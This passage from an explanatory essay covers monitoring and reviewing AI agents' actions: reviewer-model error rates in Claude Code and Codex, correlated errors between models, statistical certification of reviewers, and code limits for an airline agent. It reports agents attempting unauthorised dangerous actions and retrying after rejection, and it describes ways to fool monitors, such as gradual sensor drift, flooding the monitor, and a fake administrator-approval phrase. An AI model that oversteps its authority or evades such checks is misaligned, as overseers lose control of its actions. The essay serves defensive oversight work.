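| Defence | Planted text changes the urgency | Altered sensor readings | Planted text changes other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 29% | 54% | 18% |
| Sensor check added | 26% | 8% | 16% |
| Urgency check added | 0% | 88% | 18% |
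| Both checks added | 0% | 12% | 16% |

The urgency check by itself made sensor attacks more successful. Without the check, the model sometimes responded to the false readings by asking for an inspection, which was harmless. The check rejected that cautious answer and made the model order the maintenance that the false readings called for. The zeros in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the experiment counted an attack as successful only if it changed the urgency from what the rule required, which the check prevents.

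Neither check covers details such as part numbers. Adding a third check, on whether those details came from retrieved text, reduced the last column to zero. The sensor check is also vulnerable to gradual changes in the readings. A simulated attacker who made such changes caused false alarms on 63.8% of readings from healthy machines, because each accepted estimate became part of the history for judging the next. Resetting the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced the rate to 48.0%.

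### What a text agent lacks

*ConfGuard* relies on a law of physics that an attacker can't change. The airline's records have a few similar constraints. For example, the total refunded on a booking can't exceed the price, and a passenger can't board a flight that has already left. No such constraint links one message in a conversation to the next, so a monitor can't detect a false promise of compensation by checking whether it could follow the previous message.

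A text agent also has no state that is always safe, unlike the taxiing aircraft, which can stop. For the airline, leaving a booking unchanged is usually safe if the flight is next month, but not if the flight leaves in an hour and the passenger needs to change the booking. The nearest substitute is handing the case to staff, which works only while staff can keep up. In another test of *ConfGuard*, an attacker deliberately triggered the monitor by altering the sensor readings, which sent 96.1% of decisions to people.

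A monitor can measure how close an aircraft is to a line and brake in time. Text has no equivalent of that stopping distance, because adding a single word can make a harmless draft harmful. The harness can hold each message until something has checked it, but checking most messages requires interpreting what the words mean.

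## Can a second model be the check?

Code can't tell whether a message would mislead a passenger, or whether "sort out my trip" is a request to cancel the return flight. Staff can judge this, but they can't read everything an agent writes. A second language model can read all of it, but developers disagree about whether its verdict should determine which actions run.

### The dispute over models in the decision

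Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design record for the company's agent governance toolkit, keeps language models out of every allow-or-deny decision. Developers can test and audit a check only if the same inputs always give the same verdict. The check must also work when an outside model service is down, and be fast enough to run before every action. Microsoft accepts that judgement about open text then has to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft the policy.

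O'Reilly's article adds that a second model also reads text, so an attacker who can fool the first can try to fool the second. It recommends giving models less to judge. If an email asks a company to pay a supplier's balance, for example, a model can extract the amount, but code then compares it with the balance in the company's own records. The article still leaves a few decisions to a model, such as whether an email is phishing.

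OpenAI and Anthropic both let a model approve actions in their coding agents. They justify this partly by how people behave when they have to approve every action themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts turned off. In OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. They describe their reviewer as a compromise that "sacrifices determinism for expressivity."

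Anthropic compared its reviewer model with people in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts rejected it only about 5% of the time. The model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose database is at risk. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

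The two sides are partly answering different questions. Code is better than a model or a tired person at checking a refund limit, but when the check is for a misleading message, the alternatives to a model are a person, a ban or no check.

### How often deployed reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. Its miss rate is the share of forbidden actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it blocks.

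Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews actions in two stages. Before the model runs, code allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project. The model then gives most other actions a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same evidence again and reasons at length before making the final decision.

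The table gives the developers' own results for this reviewer and for the one in OpenAI's Codex.

| Test | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, quick stage only, real actions | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, both stages, real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, both stages, invented data theft | 5.7% | – |
| Codex, invented cases of overreach | 9.7% | – |
| Codex, invented prompt injections | 0.7% | – |

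The longer reasoning nearly eliminates false blocks but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions that Claude actually attempted, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model failed at the main task it is used for here, judging what the user has authorised. It recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

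The reviewer performed far worse when requests were deliberately ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the forbidden actions it examined and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were file edits that were never sent to the reviewer, and counting those raised the miss rate to 81.0%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload. An airline therefore has to measure the reviewer's error rate on its own passengers' requests instead of relying on a published one.

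Anthropic has since improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. On synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

### Giving the reviewer evidence

More facts help because the wording of an action may not reveal its effect. The command `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project and could delete the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called Caper. Like the system in *Tether*, Caper first runs each command in isolation, using a container without network access. A model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep the changes, whereas in *Tether* a policy in code makes that decision.

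Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without an approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
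| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects code observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Observed effects let the reviewer tell the dangerous tool from the harmless one. Without them, it prevented harm largely by treating every tool as suspect. The evidence did not make up for a weaker reviewer's poor judgement. When that reviewer received the report, it blocked far fewer safe twins, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the system, for example with a tool that acts harmlessly whenever it detects the container.

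The airline can divide the work the same way. Code can attach the payment ledger entry before a model judges whether "your refund is on its way" is misleading.

### Do two models make the same mistakes?

A second model adds little as a reviewer if it fails in the same cases as the agent. Knight and Leveson found such shared failures in programs that people had written separately, and language models show them too.

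The least independent check is a model reviewing its own action in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) compared this with showing the model the same action in a new conversation. In a test on code changes, the model rated a working change above a faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it gave the rating in the same response in which it wrote the change. In one setting, self-review made a model five times as likely to approve code that had followed a planted instruction. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect by itself, so the problem comes mainly from the shared conversation. An airline that uses one model both to act and to review should at least start a new conversation for the review.

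Using a different model removes that problem but not shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones they do make.

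Shared errors also distort marking. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

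Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about as much as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they agreed unanimously they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone. Many of the items were ones on which people also disagree, so some "errors" were defensible readings. But a separate test, in which the judges chose the better of two answers, gave a similar figure of about two independent votes.

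*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, tested 15 models on the same legal questions. Majority voting was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to use a second model from a different company. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. Their errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models, but errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong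 in the same direction.

These studies used test questions, but an airline needs to know how often the reviewer allows mistakes made by the airline's own agent. Suppose the agent proposes 10 forbidden actions in every 1,000. A reviewer that misses 10% of them lets one through. A reviewer that misses 10% of forbidden actions in general, but 60% of the kind this agent tends to propose, lets six through. Anthropic's figures may show such a gap, since its reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions Claude had actually attempted but 5.7% of invented ones. The two sets also contained different kinds of action, so shared errors are only one possible explanation.

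A reviewer can also be more independent if it reads different material from the agent. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so the agent can't talk it into approval and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether that name came from a search or the agent made it up. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* receives relevant tool results, which gives it more context but also exposes it to more of an attacker's text.

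### What can a fallible reviewer guarantee?

Suppose the airline's agent writes 1,000 messages to passengers and 20 are misleading. The reviewer gives each message a risk score, and the airline chooses the score at which to block a message. The error rates here are invented.

| Setting | Miss rate | False-block rate | Misleading messages sent | Accurate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 1% | 2 | about 10 |
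| Strict | 1% | 20% | 0.2 | 196 |

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that the available information determines the best possible trade-off between the two error rates. No combination of reviewers can beat that trade-off without better information, which is consistent with Caper's improvement from observed effects.

The chance that at least one misleading message gets out is never more than the expected number that get out. Under the strict setting, that chance is at most 20%, even if the reviewer's mistakes tend to occur together. Under the lenient setting, the expected number is 2, which gives no useful limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

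The airline still has to show that the miss rate really is 1%. Ray uses a method called conformal risk control, which works as follows:

1. The airline collects n forbidden examples that resemble those the reviewer will face.
2. The reviewer scores each one.
3. The airline chooses a blocking threshold and counts the examples that would get through. Call this number m.
4. If the next forbidden action is no different in kind from the examples, the chance of missing it is at most (m + 1)/(n + 1), averaged over the possible sets of examples.

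To keep the chance of any miss in H actions below δ, the airline needs

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ δ/H.

For 1,000 actions and a 5% limit, the right-hand side is 0.00005. The airline needs 19,999 examples, even if the reviewer catches every one. If the airline knew that no more than 20 of the 1,000 messages would be misleading, it could replace H with 20 and would need only 399 examples.

With too few examples, the method can certify only a threshold that blocks everything. Ray tested 23 judges on instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were attackers' goals, and used half of those goals at a time to set the threshold. With 17 or 18 examples, even a perfect judge can't be certified to meet a 5% limit for a single action, so every judge's threshold blocked everything. At a 10% limit, one judge missed 1.0% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78.0% of the legitimate requests.

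The airline could instead calibrate on complete sessions, which removes the factor H, and 19 representative sessions without a miss would support a 5% limit per session. But those sessions must be recorded with the reviewer in place, because a blocked agent tries something else. When Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a reviewer, 34 attacks succeeded only without the reviewer and 5 only with it.

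An attacker can also make forbidden actions look safer than any of the examples. If this can raise the miss probability by up to η per action, the limit becomes δ + Hη. Over 1,000 actions, an η of only 0.001 makes the limit useless. In Ray's test, adding a short phrase about an administrator's approval raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Risks also accumulate across steps. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent tries to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier finds a 45% chance that the first message contains protected information and a 25% chance that the second does. A check that applies a 50% threshold to each message separately allows this. If the two risks were independent, the chance that at least one message is sensitive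 would be 59%. Without that assumption, it could be as high as 70%, the sum of the two. The paper's system calculates such an upper limit for a whole chain of actions and blocks the next action if the limit is too high.

The same reasoning limits what a second reviewer adds. If two reviewers each miss 10% of forbidden actions, the airline can't promise that fewer than 10% will get past both unless it has evidence of how often they miss the same ones.

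Solko-Breslin and colleagues estimate each error rate from tests, then use the upper end of its confidence interval. For a reviewer that missed 10 of 100 examples, they would use a miss rate of about 16%. They assume that attackers can't change these rates and leave testing that assumption to others. The guarantee is therefore better suited to ordinary mistakes than to prompt injection.

### Why irreversible actions are different

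Let p be the probability that an action is forbidden, given everything the reviewer has received. If a miss costs M and a false block costs B, blocking is cheaper on average when

p > B/(B + M).

Suppose delaying a harmless message is a loss of 1 unit, and sending a misleading message that the airline can correct the next day is a loss of 20. The reviewer should then block any message with more than about a 5% chance of being misleading. For a payment that nobody can recover, the loss might be 10,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.01%. The airline would need tens of thousands of examples to show that a reviewer can detect a risk that small. Until it has them, it must send such payments to a person or forbid them.

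When mistakes are reversible, the airline also has time to find them and adjust the threshold, but this doesn't help with the first irreversible mistake. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that shows an agent its file changes after each command so the agent can undo them. On a benchmark that included leaked credentials, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 19.7% with no approval step, because nobody can take back a credential once the agent has sent it.

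### Limiting what the verdict can unlock

A mixed design uses the model's judgement without relying on it for everything. Code first rejects whatever is forbidden outright. It then lets routine actions run and asks the model about the rest. For an action a:

run(a) = C(a) and (R(a) or V(a))

A second model can review actions that code doesn't class as routine, but its approval can't override the limits set in code. For the most serious actions, code can require a person's approval instead.

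| Airline action | Limit in code | Effect of the model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the passenger's own booking | Must match the login session | None, because it runs without review |
| Send a message | Only to the passenger's recorded address | Sends it or passes it to staff |
| Give a goodwill voucher | At most 50 per booking and 2,000 a day in total | Approves it within those limits |
| Refund more than 500 | Staff must approve | Can add a warning for staff |
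| Refund more than the price paid | Forbidden | None |

Codex works in a similar way. OpenAI describes its reviewer as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because turning it on doesn't widen the sandbox's file or network limits. Trębacz and colleagues describe a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue.

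Code also has to limit repeated attempts. Codex interrupts the agent after three rejections in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. An agent that spreads its attempts among enough harmless requests could stay below both limits. Claude Code also stops the agent after three rejections in a row, but its other limit is 20 rejections in a whole session, no matter how far apart they are.

A ban is only as reliable as the component that enforces it. Claude Code's reviewer model is designed never to approve certain categories of action, called "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company. But the model still has to recognise when an action falls into one of these categories. A network rule that blocks every unapproved address applies whether or not the model recognises the action.

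For some of these actions, the airline can calculate the most it could lose if an attacker fooled the reviewer every time. For vouchers, that is 2,000 a day. Code can't similarly limit the harm from a misleading message, because it can control who receives messages and how many go out, but not what a passenger does after believing one.
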